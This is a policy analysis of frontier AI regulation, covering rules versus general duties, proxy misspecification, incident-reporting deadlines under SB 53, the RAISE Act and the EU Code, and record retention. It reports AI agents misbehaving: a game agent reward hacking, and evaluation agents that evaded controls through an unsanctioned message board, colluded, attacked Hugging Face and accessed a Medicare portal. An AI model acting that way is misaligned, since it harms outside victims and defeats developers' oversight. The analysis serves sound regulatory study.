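Whether misaligned incentives justify fixing a requirement probably depends on how far the conduct it specifies is from its purpose. Volkswagen could cheat because the official emissions test stood in for driving on real roads. A developer has less room to cheat on a rule requiring it to send the regulator a certain document by a certain date, although it can still fill the document with vague text. Misaligned incentives are therefore a good reason to fix reporting and record-keeping requirements now, but a much weaker reason to fix a list of safety tests, which a developer could train its model to pass.

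### When a fixed rule costs less

Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards*. By a standard he means an open-ended requirement like a general duty, not a technical standard. A rule usually costs more to create, but a general duty usually costs more for firms to interpret and for regulators or courts to apply.

This can be written as an inequality. Let *R* be the cost of writing the rule and *D* the cost of writing the duty. Let *r* and *d* be the costs of applying each of them to one case, counting both the firm's work and the regulator's, and let *n* be the number of cases. The rule is cheaper overall if

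*R* + *nr* < *D* + *nd*

or, provided that *d* is greater than *r*, if

*n* > (*R* − *D*) / (*d* − *r*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed rule costs $2 million to research and write, and a general duty costs $200,000. Applying the rule costs $10,000 a case, and applying the duty costs $100,000, mostly for the time of lawyers, consultants and inspectors. The rule costs $1.8 million more to write but saves $90,000 a case, so it breaks even at 20 cases. Speed limits are far past that point because the same question comes up millions of times a day.

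A fixed rule can be cheaper than a general duty even though only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, because the savings depend on the number of cases, not the number of firms. If five developers each face the question once a year, the detailed rule takes four years to pay for itself. If each developer releases four models a year and the requirement applies to every release, it takes one year. Some rules also cost little to write. If a reporting deadline costs only $90,000 more to write than a duty to report promptly, and saves as much per case as the detailed rule, it breaks even on the first case.

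The cases must also be alike, or one rule will not suit them all. A lawmaker can add exceptions and branches. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after people act, so a rule can be complicated and a duty can be simple. But every branch makes the rule harder to write, and with five developers, each branch might apply to only one company.

Administrative costs are small next to the harm that regulators of frontier AI hope to prevent, so the comparison should also include the cost of mistakes. If the detailed rule suits frontier models badly and adds $200,000 of expected harm to each case, it costs $210,000 a case against $100,000 for the duty, and the total difference grows with the number of cases. A weak regulator can reverse this result, because the extra harm arises under the duty if the regulator regularly accepts poor arguments from developers.

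If a duty requires weighing cost against risk, the developer can exaggerate what a precaution would cost, because it knows more about that than the regulator does. A fixed rule that does not depend on cost removes that opportunity.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily find out than a duty whose content a court decides after they have acted. This matters a great deal where one accident could be catastrophic. Regulators can partly solve the problem by deciding what a duty requires before anyone acts, as nuclear inspectors do when they review a safety case at a hold point. That takes skilled staff, and the cost belongs in *d*.

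### How a proxy comes apart from its purpose

Rules that are easy to apply usually rely on a proxy that is easy to observe. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock examine what happens when that proxy stops serving the rule's purpose. They take the idea of misspecification from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, because points were easier to measure than its place in the race. The agent found that it could score more by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

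A legal rule can cover too much or too little for its purpose. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule covers too much if its purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, because it also bans electric cars, and too little if its purpose is to keep out loud music, because anyone can carry in a speaker.

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered too little. After record companies and equipment makers had argued for years about whether people could lawfully copy music at home, Congress allowed the copying but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. It expected digital audio tape recorders to become a standard household appliance and wrote a detailed scheme around them. The Act applied to devices that could copy "digital musical recordings", a term that excluded recordings on any object that also held computer programs,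 which in practice left out hard drives.

The tape recorders never caught on, and people started copying music with computers instead. When the recording industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device because it copied files from a hard drive. The judges recognised that this ruling would "effectively eviscerate the Act". According to Winter and Bullock, the Act was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

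In 1992, Congress wanted to control repeated digital copying and assumed that a certain type of machine would do most of it. The copying moved to other machines, without anyone having to cheat, while the legal definition stayed the same. A Senate report had recorded Congress's purpose, but the court would not read the definition beyond its plain words to serve that purpose.

Governments can also exploit such gaps. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union planned missiles that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing a circuit, so they would never legally be "in orbit".

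Broader wording does not always help. In 1998 Congress banned the distribution of any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed mainly to break copy protection. One of the law's architects said its target was physical "black boxes" for pirates. The boxes never became common, and courts applied the ban to software and to links to websites that offered such software, which raised free speech questions that Congress had not anticipated.

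To apply this test, a lawmaker should state the rule's purpose, identify what an inspector would check, and ask what could make the two diverge. The gap is wide when the rule uses a number as a proxy for danger, as with training compute, and narrow when it requires the very thing the regulator wants, such as a record. Even then, the definitions need care, because a deadline for reporting "incidents" won't cover new kinds of failure if the law defines an incident by listing the kinds known today.

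Winter and Bullock suggest using as few proxies as possible, reviewing rules often, updating them quickly, and stating each rule's purpose clearly in the rule itself. Stating the purpose would help most where the wording is ambiguous, so it might not have saved the recording Act, whose wording was plain.

### How long a rule will last

A rule for AI also has to last long enough to be worth writing. The formula below is this reference's own illustration, not an established result. Suppose a rule serves its purpose for *L* months and then stops, and the authorities take *U* months to replace it. If the replacement lasts as long as the original, the cycle repeats, and the rule is out of date for

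*U* / (*L* + *U*)

of the time. If a replacement takes 24 months, a rule that works for 14 months is out of date for 24/38, or 63%, of the time. A rule that works for 180 months, or 15 years, is out of date for 24/204, or 12%.

| Rule works for | Out of date if replacement takes 3 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 18% | 63% | 81% |
| 72 months | 4% | 25% | 45% |
| 180 months | 2% | 12% | 25% |

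The formula assumes that work on the replacement starts only after the old rule has failed. A regulator that starts a year early can cut the 63% to 12/26, or 46%. To avoid any gap, it would have to begin drafting the replacement ten months before the current rule took effect. But if the drafters rely on what they knew at the start of a 24-month process, a rule with a 14-month life may already be out of date when it takes effect.

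Lawmakers will not know *L* in advance. Congress presumably thought that its recording Act would last. But lawmakers can ask which developments would defeat a rule and roughly when to expect them, and even a rough guess is useful when it can distinguish one year from fifteen. A rule about the score on a test that models may soon be too capable for belongs near the top of the table, while a rule about who receives a report belongs near the bottom.

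A short-lived rule also changes Kaplow's comparison, because it applies to fewer cases. The rule in the earlier example needed 20 cases to break even. At five cases a year, it would apply to about six cases in 14 months and 75 in 180 months.

An outdated rule does less harm if it only sets a minimum, because developers must still meet the general duty beyond it and the main harm is wasted effort.

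### The case against technology-specific law

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers should write very few rules for AI, whether fixed or goal-setting. He argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, repeatedly provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation. The law already provides compensation for harm, enforces contracts, protects people and property through due process, and punishes crime. He thinks judges can apply these general principles to new technologies case by case, as they have done before.

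Much of his argument is that legislators and agencies cannot gather the scattered and changing information that a detailed rule needs. Well-organised companies also influence the drafting, and the resulting rules often favour them over smaller competitors. His example is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. Early rules can also lock in early designs.

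He also describes "ossification", in which rulemaking becomes so burdened with procedure and legal risk that agencies stop updating their rules and turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are less open and accountable. In the durability formula, ossification makes *U* larger, so this objection is strongest against rules with short lives. The objection also applies to the obvious remedy of putting details in guidance that an agency can change quickly.

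Dickinson accepts some new law, but thinks that changes in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". Some of the fixed rules that do well on the tests above nearly fit this description. For example, a duty to report serious accidents within a set time is modest and does not depend on how an AI model works. State AI laws also limit the burden on small developers by reserving their heavier requirements for companies with large revenues.

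His alternative is harder to defend where one failure could harm very many people. Courts usually act after harm has occurred, and a developer may not have enough money to compensate everyone. Judges also need a steady supply of cases to develop general principles, and catastrophes are rare.

General law also depends on evidence. Someone who sues a developer for ignoring a known danger will need to know what its tests found and when its managers learned of it. A court can order the developer to hand over records of this only if the developer kept them.

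## Incident reporting deadlines

Even a seemingly simple fixed rule, such as a 72-hour reporting deadline, requires a developer to know which events count as incidents, when the 72 hours begin, who should receive the report, whether to follow it up, and what the penalty is for not reporting. Lawmakers have defined some of these precisely and left others vague. If the definition of an incident is narrow or the starting point is vague, the deadline may never apply.

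### What developers must report, and to whom

Most American texts follow California's list. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
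- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

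The same four kinds of incident appear in New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan released, is broader because it drops the injury condition, so any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control would count.

A second House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would let the Commerce Department set the reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice translates this into four deadlines, depending on the type of harm.

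| Instrument | Reportable event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same four | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
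| All three states | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk | An "appropriate" authority |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days from awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days from the same point | AI Office |
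| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days from the same point | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days from the same point | AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Four kinds, with fewer injury conditions | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Set by the Commerce Department | 7 days from discovery | Commerce Department |
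| Anthropic's draft bill | An "imminent enumerated risk" that an outside evaluator finds | 72 hours | Commerce Department |

The European deadlines give a developer five times as long to report a death as to report a failure of the power grid. This probably reflects how much a quick warning can still help, since a power failure may be spreading and the authorities can act on it.

Anthropic's draft is the only text here that would require evaluators to report within 72 hours. According to Baker Botts, developers would also have to report major safety incidents. A risk is enough to trigger the evaluators' duty, so their report could arrive before anyone is hurt.

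The states' 24-hour rule sets a deadline but does not specify who should receive the report. During an emergency, the developer must work out which authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which could mean the police, a public health department or a federal agency. Naming a default recipient would remove this problem with almost no added burden.

A developer covered by all three state laws would report the same incident to four bodies. To reduce the duplication, each state allows its agency to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter. Numeric deadlines make it easier to judge whether a federal rule meets that test. A federal 72-hour deadline would match New York's and Illinois's, while Moran's seven-day deadline would be stricter than California's but looser than the other two.

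### When the deadline starts

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. California's statute gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident, but an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. The statute's wording governs, and the difference is large whenever a developer takes weeks to notice an incident.

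New York changed the starting point for its reporting deadline more than once. The first version of the RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours from when they learned of an incident, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred, according to National Law Review. When Governor Hochul signed that version, she issued a memo announcing amendments. Under the memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the deadline starts once the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred. A developer could then postpone the deadline by delaying that determination.

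The final text, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), contains both starting points, joined by "or". A developer might argue that it can choose the later one, but that reading would leave the belief test with no effect, because facts that support a reasonable belief normally come before a formal determination. Illinois avoids this argument by using reasonable belief alone.

Even a reasonable-belief test counts only facts the developer has learned. A company that never checks what its AI agents did overnight learns nothing and owes no report. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) raises a similar problem, because its 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator of a personal data breach starts only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. Twitter's Irish subsidiary reported a breach on 8 January 2019, a day after learning of it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission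 still fined the subsidiary €450,000, because its American parent had recognised the problem by 3 January and should have told it promptly. An AI law could likewise treat a developer as knowing whatever its staff and contractors know.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay, a general duty that stops them from putting off the fixed deadline indefinitely.

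The state AI laws also do not require the reporting form to include the date the developer learned of the incident, although the deadline runs from about then. Each law does require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The agencies could add the date of discovery to their forms, but they would still need preserved logs and messages to check it.

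### Follow-up reports and penalties

In all three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. It can therefore leave a mistaken first report uncorrected, as long as that report did not break the separate ban on materially false or misleading statements. The EU Code requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. New York could move in that direction by regulation, since its new office may consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

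California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations, and so does Illinois's, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. In California and New York, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and hides an incident faces no civil penalty under either clause.

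The fines are modest for a large developer. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would lose about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation. Under the GDPR, the fine for failing to notify a breach can reach 2% of worldwide annual turnover, or €10 million if that is higher.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. In August METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. According to its investigation, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

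The last day for a first report would depend on the starting point:

| Starting point | 72 hours end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins, 11 July | 14 July | 26 July |
| Attack ends, 13 July | 16 July | 28 July |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | 19 July | 31 July |
| OpenAI identifies its agents, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

A 72-hour deadline starting from the attack would have expired at least four days before OpenAI knew of its part in it. Companies could comply with such a rule only by luck. A 15-day deadline would have left OpenAI about a week to report, so a long deadline can make a badly chosen starting point look workable.

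Hugging Face's disclosure would not have started OpenAI's deadline by itself, because it was not evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. But if OpenAI already had facts pointing to its agents, New York's 72 hours could have run out on 19 July, a day before OpenAI reached its conclusion. From 20 July, OpenAI would have had little room to argue that the deadline had not started under a reasonable-belief test, since a finding that something probably happened is a reasonable belief. Under the governor's original wording, OpenAI could have argued that "probably" was not yet a determination.

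It is less clear whether the deadline applied at all. Only California's law was in force in July, but all three state laws now list the same four kinds of incident. Assuming the agents ran on a model above the compute threshold, the deadline applied only if the incident was one of those kinds. Two require death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. Baker Botts wrote in November that, based on the incident reports the leading laboratories had disclosed, there had been no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths.

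The remaining category is deception. The agents' message board evaded a control that OpenAI had placed on them, though a lawyer could dispute whether using it was a "deceptive technique". The exception for evaluations probably would not apply, because a test of hacking ability is not designed to elicit deception of the developer. The statute also lists autonomous cyberattacks as catastrophic conduct, which supports a finding of increased risk. So OpenAI may well have owed California a report by 4 August, but that depends on a contestable reading of one clause.

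Other definitions fit the event better. The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, but any ordinary sense of the term covers agents that leave a test to attack another company. Under the Act, the report would have been due by 23 July, the day the bill was introduced in the House. The EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches would have given OpenAI until 25 July, if the breach counted as serious. Moran's bill allows seven days, which would have moved the deadline to 27 July. According to PYMNTS, that bill's list includes models that try to evade human oversight, although the Commerce Department would still set the thresholds.

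The victim gave the earliest public warning here. All three state laws require a channel for the public to report incidents, but agencies are free to ignore those reports. An agency that read a victim's report could ask each large developer to check its logs, and a developer might then find the facts that start its own reporting deadline.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Australian case, a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI became aware of the access in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

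If the deadline ran from the access itself, 72 hours would have ended on 21 June and 15 days on 3 July, both weeks before OpenAI knew. If it ran from when OpenAI learned of the access, a report on 10 September would have missed a 72-hour deadline whatever the day in August. It would have missed a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI learned on or before 25 August. The definition of an incident is again an obstacle, because access to a portal meets none of the injury or damage conditions in the state laws.

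Even if the developer had reported to California on time, the report might not have reached the Australian government. SB 53 lets the state share reports with its legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but its list of recipients does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which probably includes foreign governments. Neither state requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. Notifying the victim should be a fixed rule, because the victim can then change passwords and close the security gap.

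The case also shows the limits of a deadline that runs from awareness. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to notice, and no reporting deadline could have shortened that time. The general duty therefore has to cover detection. California, for example, requires large developers to describe how they identify critical incidents but sets no standard for how quickly they should identify them.

### Whether short deadlines produce poor reports

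A reporting deadline may lead a company in the middle of an emergency to file an incomplete or wrong report, or to report every minor event to be safe. Experience with the GDPR gives some support to this objection. In September 2018, four months after the GDPR took effect, James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, said that its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third of callers decided, after talking to his staff, that they didn't have to report anything. He also described incomplete reports and companies that thought the 72-hour deadline meant 72 working hours.

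A short deadline does not guarantee speed either. Booking.com learned of a breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February, 22 days late, and the Dutch regulator fined it €475,000. In the United States, some listed companies used the SEC's form for material cyberattacks to disclose attacks they had not judged material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to disclose such attacks elsewhere, so that investors could tell which attacks were material.

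Many regulators split the report into stages. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity in essential services, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The GDPR lets an organisation supply details in phases when it cannot give them all at once. The American Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for a first report within 72 hours after an organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and for supplements when substantial new information appears.

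On 23 July, three days after identifying its agents, OpenAI could have reported when the attack happened, who was targeted, that its agents were probably responsible and what it had done to contain them. It could not have reliably explained why hundreds of agents joined in. METR published its account on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI identified the agents. A law that required a full explanation within 72 hours would have led to guesswork, while one that let OpenAI wait for the explanation before reporting would have left the authorities uninformed for five weeks.

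Staged reporting works only if the later report is compulsory, and the state laws are weakest on this point. In New York, a developer that files a three-sentence report and no follow-up has probably complied. A better rule would require very little in the first 72 hours and set a date for the next report, perhaps 30 days later.

Excessive reporting is a smaller worry for frontier AI than for data breaches. Any business with a customer list can have a breach, but only a few companies develop frontier AI, and they will not make 500 calls a week about real emergencies. However, each may run thousands of agents, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control," so the term could cover an agent that opens a file it was told to leave alone. An agency could let developers report such events together once a month and keep the 72-hour deadline for events that affect outsiders or defeat an important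 safeguard.

### Which parts go out of date

Under the durability test, a deadline should outlast the list of events it applies to. New York offers some support for this. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original list, which included a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event suggested a capacity for critical harm. Penalties for a first violation went up to $10 million, and reports went to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The final Act changed the list, the penalty and the recipient, but kept the 72-hour deadline.

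The evidence is weaker than it looks. New York narrowed its list as part of a political agreement that brought the Act closer to California's, not because technology had made the list outdated. The abandoned list would have dealt better with the attack on Hugging Face.

Lawmakers have also changed the length of the deadline. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reports within 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Federal proposals moved in the opposite direction, from 15 days in an earlier draft known as GAAIA to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. These changes reflect different views of how much to ask of developers, and most of them happened before any deadline had taken effect.

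Experience with deadlines already in force is more encouraging. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches had applied for seven and a half years, and drawn years of complaints about the burden, when the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend it by one day, to 96 hours. The proposal would also have limited reports to breaches likely to pose a high risk.

A long deadline may become outdated, though. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and agents are likely to work faster in future. A report that arrives on the fifteenth day can help investigators but will rarely help anyone stop an attack, so California's 15-day deadline already looks too slow for autonomous attacks. A 72-hour deadline with a 24-hour rule for emergencies could plausibly remain adequate for a decade.

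Problems with California's list appeared much sooner. The governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and less than ten months later a serious incident fell outside three of its four categories. Perhaps the legislature meant to exclude harmless escapes to spare developers and the state the paperwork. But it also wrote a broader purpose into the statute, to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An event that causes no injury can be good evidence of an emerging risk.

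SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" inconsistently. Its whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage, while its reporting provisions exclude such a theft.

Later proposals tend to cover more types of incident. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, as summarised by Crowell & Moring, includes loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. Under it, developers would report "promptly", with no numerical deadline. Combining her list with the FRONTIER Act's deadline would make more sense than using either alone.

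A more durable definition would describe an event's effect. The GDPR covers any security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, whatever technology is involved, and this definition has worked for ransomware and cloud computing. An AI equivalent might cover any event in which a model defeats a safeguard or enters someone else's systems without permission. Developers would have to use more judgement about what qualifies, but the 72-hour deadline and the point at which it starts could stay fixed.

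Otherwise someone has to keep the list current. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to designate the models it covers within 180 days of enactment. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts New York, where a regulator can make rules, with California, which relies on recommendations to the legislature. California's Department of Technology makes those recommendations through a yearly review, which must consider the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department has no duty to consider whether the definition of an incident should change after the attack on Hugging Face.

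## Record retention

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027 and deletes the test results and safety records in 2028, and someone uses the model to cause serious harm in 2030. A regulator judging the release against the general duty could then see only the outcome, which does not prove that the decision to release the model was wrong.

A retention rule requires a firm to keep certain records for a set time. The British nuclear licence is mostly goal-setting, but it sets a default retention period of 30 years. Records can also protect the developer. California and New York ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that relies on this exemption will have to show what it knew at the time.

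A duty to keep records covers only the records that exist, so a company worried about lawsuits can comply by writing less down. The rule therefore has to require companies to create records as well as keep them. An early version of New York's RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to retain that information.

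### The kinds of record

Five kinds of record matter for judging a frontier developer, and each answers a different question.

- **Safety frameworks and their versions.** California and New York require large developers to follow their own frameworks, which they can change. Anyone judging a decision made in March needs the text that was in force in March.
- **Evaluation results and transcripts.** A score shows how often a model succeeded. A transcript, the full record of prompts, answers and tool use, can show whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the test software crashed.
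- **Logs of agent activity.** These show which commands an AI agent ran, which systems it reached and what it sent to other agents. An incident chronology depends on them.
- **Model weights and checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training. Without the weights, nobody can run a new test on an old model.
- **Release decisions.** These show who approved a release, on what evidence and over whose objections.

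### What the legal texts require

The table gives the retention periods in the European and American texts, including two American versions that never took effect. "High-risk" systems are those that the EU's AI Act regulates because of their use, for example in hiring. They are a separate category from general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| Text | Records | Period | Starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
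| EU AI Act, Article 18 (high-risk systems) | Technical and quality-management documentation, decisions of outside certifiers, declaration of conformity | 10 years | Placing the system on the market or putting it into service |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 (high-risk systems) | Automatic logs under the provider's control | At least 6 months | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 54 (general-purpose models from outside the EU) | Copy of the technical documentation, held by the provider's EU representative | 10 years | Placing the model on the market |
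| EU Code, Transparency chapter | Model documentation, including earlier versions | 10 years | Placing the model on the market |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Descriptions of architecture, integration into systems, evaluations and mitigations | At least 10 years | Placing the model on the market |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Information gathered on serious incidents | At least 5 years | Date of the document or the incident, whichever is later |
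| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Not stated |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol and dated revisions | Availability of the model plus 5 years | End of availability |
| New York RAISE bill, early print (superseded) | Safety protocol and revisions, test records, audit reports | Deployment plus 5 years | End of deployment |

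The European retention periods for advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models come mainly from the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Article 54 of the AI Act is binding, but it covers only the documentation that the Act already requires, not transcripts or logs. The ten-year rule for high-risk systems also covers formal paperwork, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*.

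The European Commission's *Article 12* also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the current version of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 19*, the duty to keep those logs starts on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An agent that writes code inside an AI company will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

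In the United States, the surviving duty is much narrower. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the first RAISE Act, lets a developer redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. AGORA's copy of the Californian statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains the same clause.

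This clause has a large gap because both states require a large developer to publish only summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. A summary can omit details without redacting them, so a developer that writes a vague one may have nothing to retain. Earlier drafts would have closed the gap. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, which still required developers to keep replicable test records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The final text dropped that duty when New York adopted most of California's wording.

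Enforcement is weak as well. New York's penalty clause covers failing to publish or transmit a required document, making false statements, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the developer's own framework. It does not mention destroying retained information early. A developer could make retention enforceable by promising it in its framework, and METR's (2025) framework outline, based on the EU Code, includes a heading for record keeping. But a developer that made no such promise could delete the evidence without penalty under the clause, and the Attorney General would then struggle to prove that it had broken the rest of its framework.

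### When the period starts

A retention period that starts when the model goes on the market has two weaknesses. The period may never start for a model that the developer uses only internally, even if thousands of agents run on it. And a document written late in the model's life need not be kept for long. If a developer evaluates a model again nine years after release, the Code's minimum period for that evaluation ends a year later. The Code avoids this for incident records by counting from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

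The early New York bill would have required developers to keep records until five years after deployment ended, which would have protected the records for as long as people were using the model. The EU Code sets a flat 10 years, so the two periods are equal for a model in service for five years. Developers have tended to replace frontier models well before that, so the EU period would usually be longer, but New York's would have been longer for a model that stayed in use for a decade. A combined rule could use whichever date is later and count extensive internal use as deployment.

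No research has established that either five or ten years is the right retention period. Records need to be kept long enough for harm to appear and for investigators to trace it, and there is little experience of how long either takes with AI. Keeping documents for ten years instead of five mostly adds storage costs, which are low.

### Records that none of these texts protect

Agent logs are the most serious omission. The EU Code would cover a log that a signatory collects while investigating a serious incident, but it sets no retention period for ordinary logs before anyone has noticed a problem. Neither state law sets one.

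Evaluation transcripts have nearly as little protection. The Code requires a "detailed description" of the evaluations, with their results and strategies, but a signatory can write that description and then delete the transcripts. A later investigator would have to rely on the developer's account of its own tests. None of the texts in the table requires anyone to keep weights or checkpoints.

The Code only partly covers records of release decisions. Signatories must "keep track of" the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and of their reasons for choosing particular methods, so that they can show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The Code does not specify how long they must keep this information. It also allows them to leave it scattered and compile it only when the Office asks, by which time the staff involved may have left. A one-page record signed when the decision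 is made would be easier to trust. It could state who approved the release, which framework version and test results they relied on, and any objection from the safety staff.

Some companies will object that written dissent will help anyone who sues them, and that employees will stop being candid. Those are good reasons to require only a short formal record rather than every email and chat message, but some record is still needed, since a developer that made a careful decision also needs to be able to prove it.

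### Which part of the rule goes out of date

As with incident deadlines, the retention period should stay fixed when the list of records it covers changes. The Californian and New York drafts of 2024 and 2025 listed safety protocols, tests and audits, but not agent logs. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents' messages to each other were among the most useful evidence.

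A rule that describes records by their purpose stays useful longer than one that names formats. The New York bill's replication standard, for example, would apply to any future kind of test. An equivalent standard for AI agents could require logs that let an outsider reconstruct what each agent did, when, and on whose instructions. Inspectors would have to judge whether a log was good enough, so this requirement would be closer to a general duty than to a fixed rule.

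### How much space agent logs need

The volume of logs grows with the number of agents, so a rule to keep everything could become very expensive. The following estimate is illustrative, and every input is an assumption:

- 10,000 agents run all day, every day of the year.
- Each agent takes one action every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day.
- Each action adds 5 kilobytes of new text, covering the model's reasoning, the command and the result.
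- Compression shrinks the text to a quarter of its size.
- Storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, or $240 a year.

The agents take 10,000 × 8,640 = 86.4 million actions a day. At 5 kilobytes each, that is 432 gigabytes a day and about 158 terabytes a year, or 39 terabytes after compression. Under a five-year rule, the developer eventually holds 197 terabytes of compressed records, at a cost of about $47,000 a year.

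Screenshots change the result for agents that operate a computer by looking at images of the screen. If each action also saves a 200-kilobyte image that does not compress further, the images add about 6,300 terabytes a year.

| Illustrative case | New data per year | Held under a 6-month rule | Held under a 5-year rule | Yearly cost, 5-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents, text | 39 TB | 20 TB | 197 TB | $47,000 |
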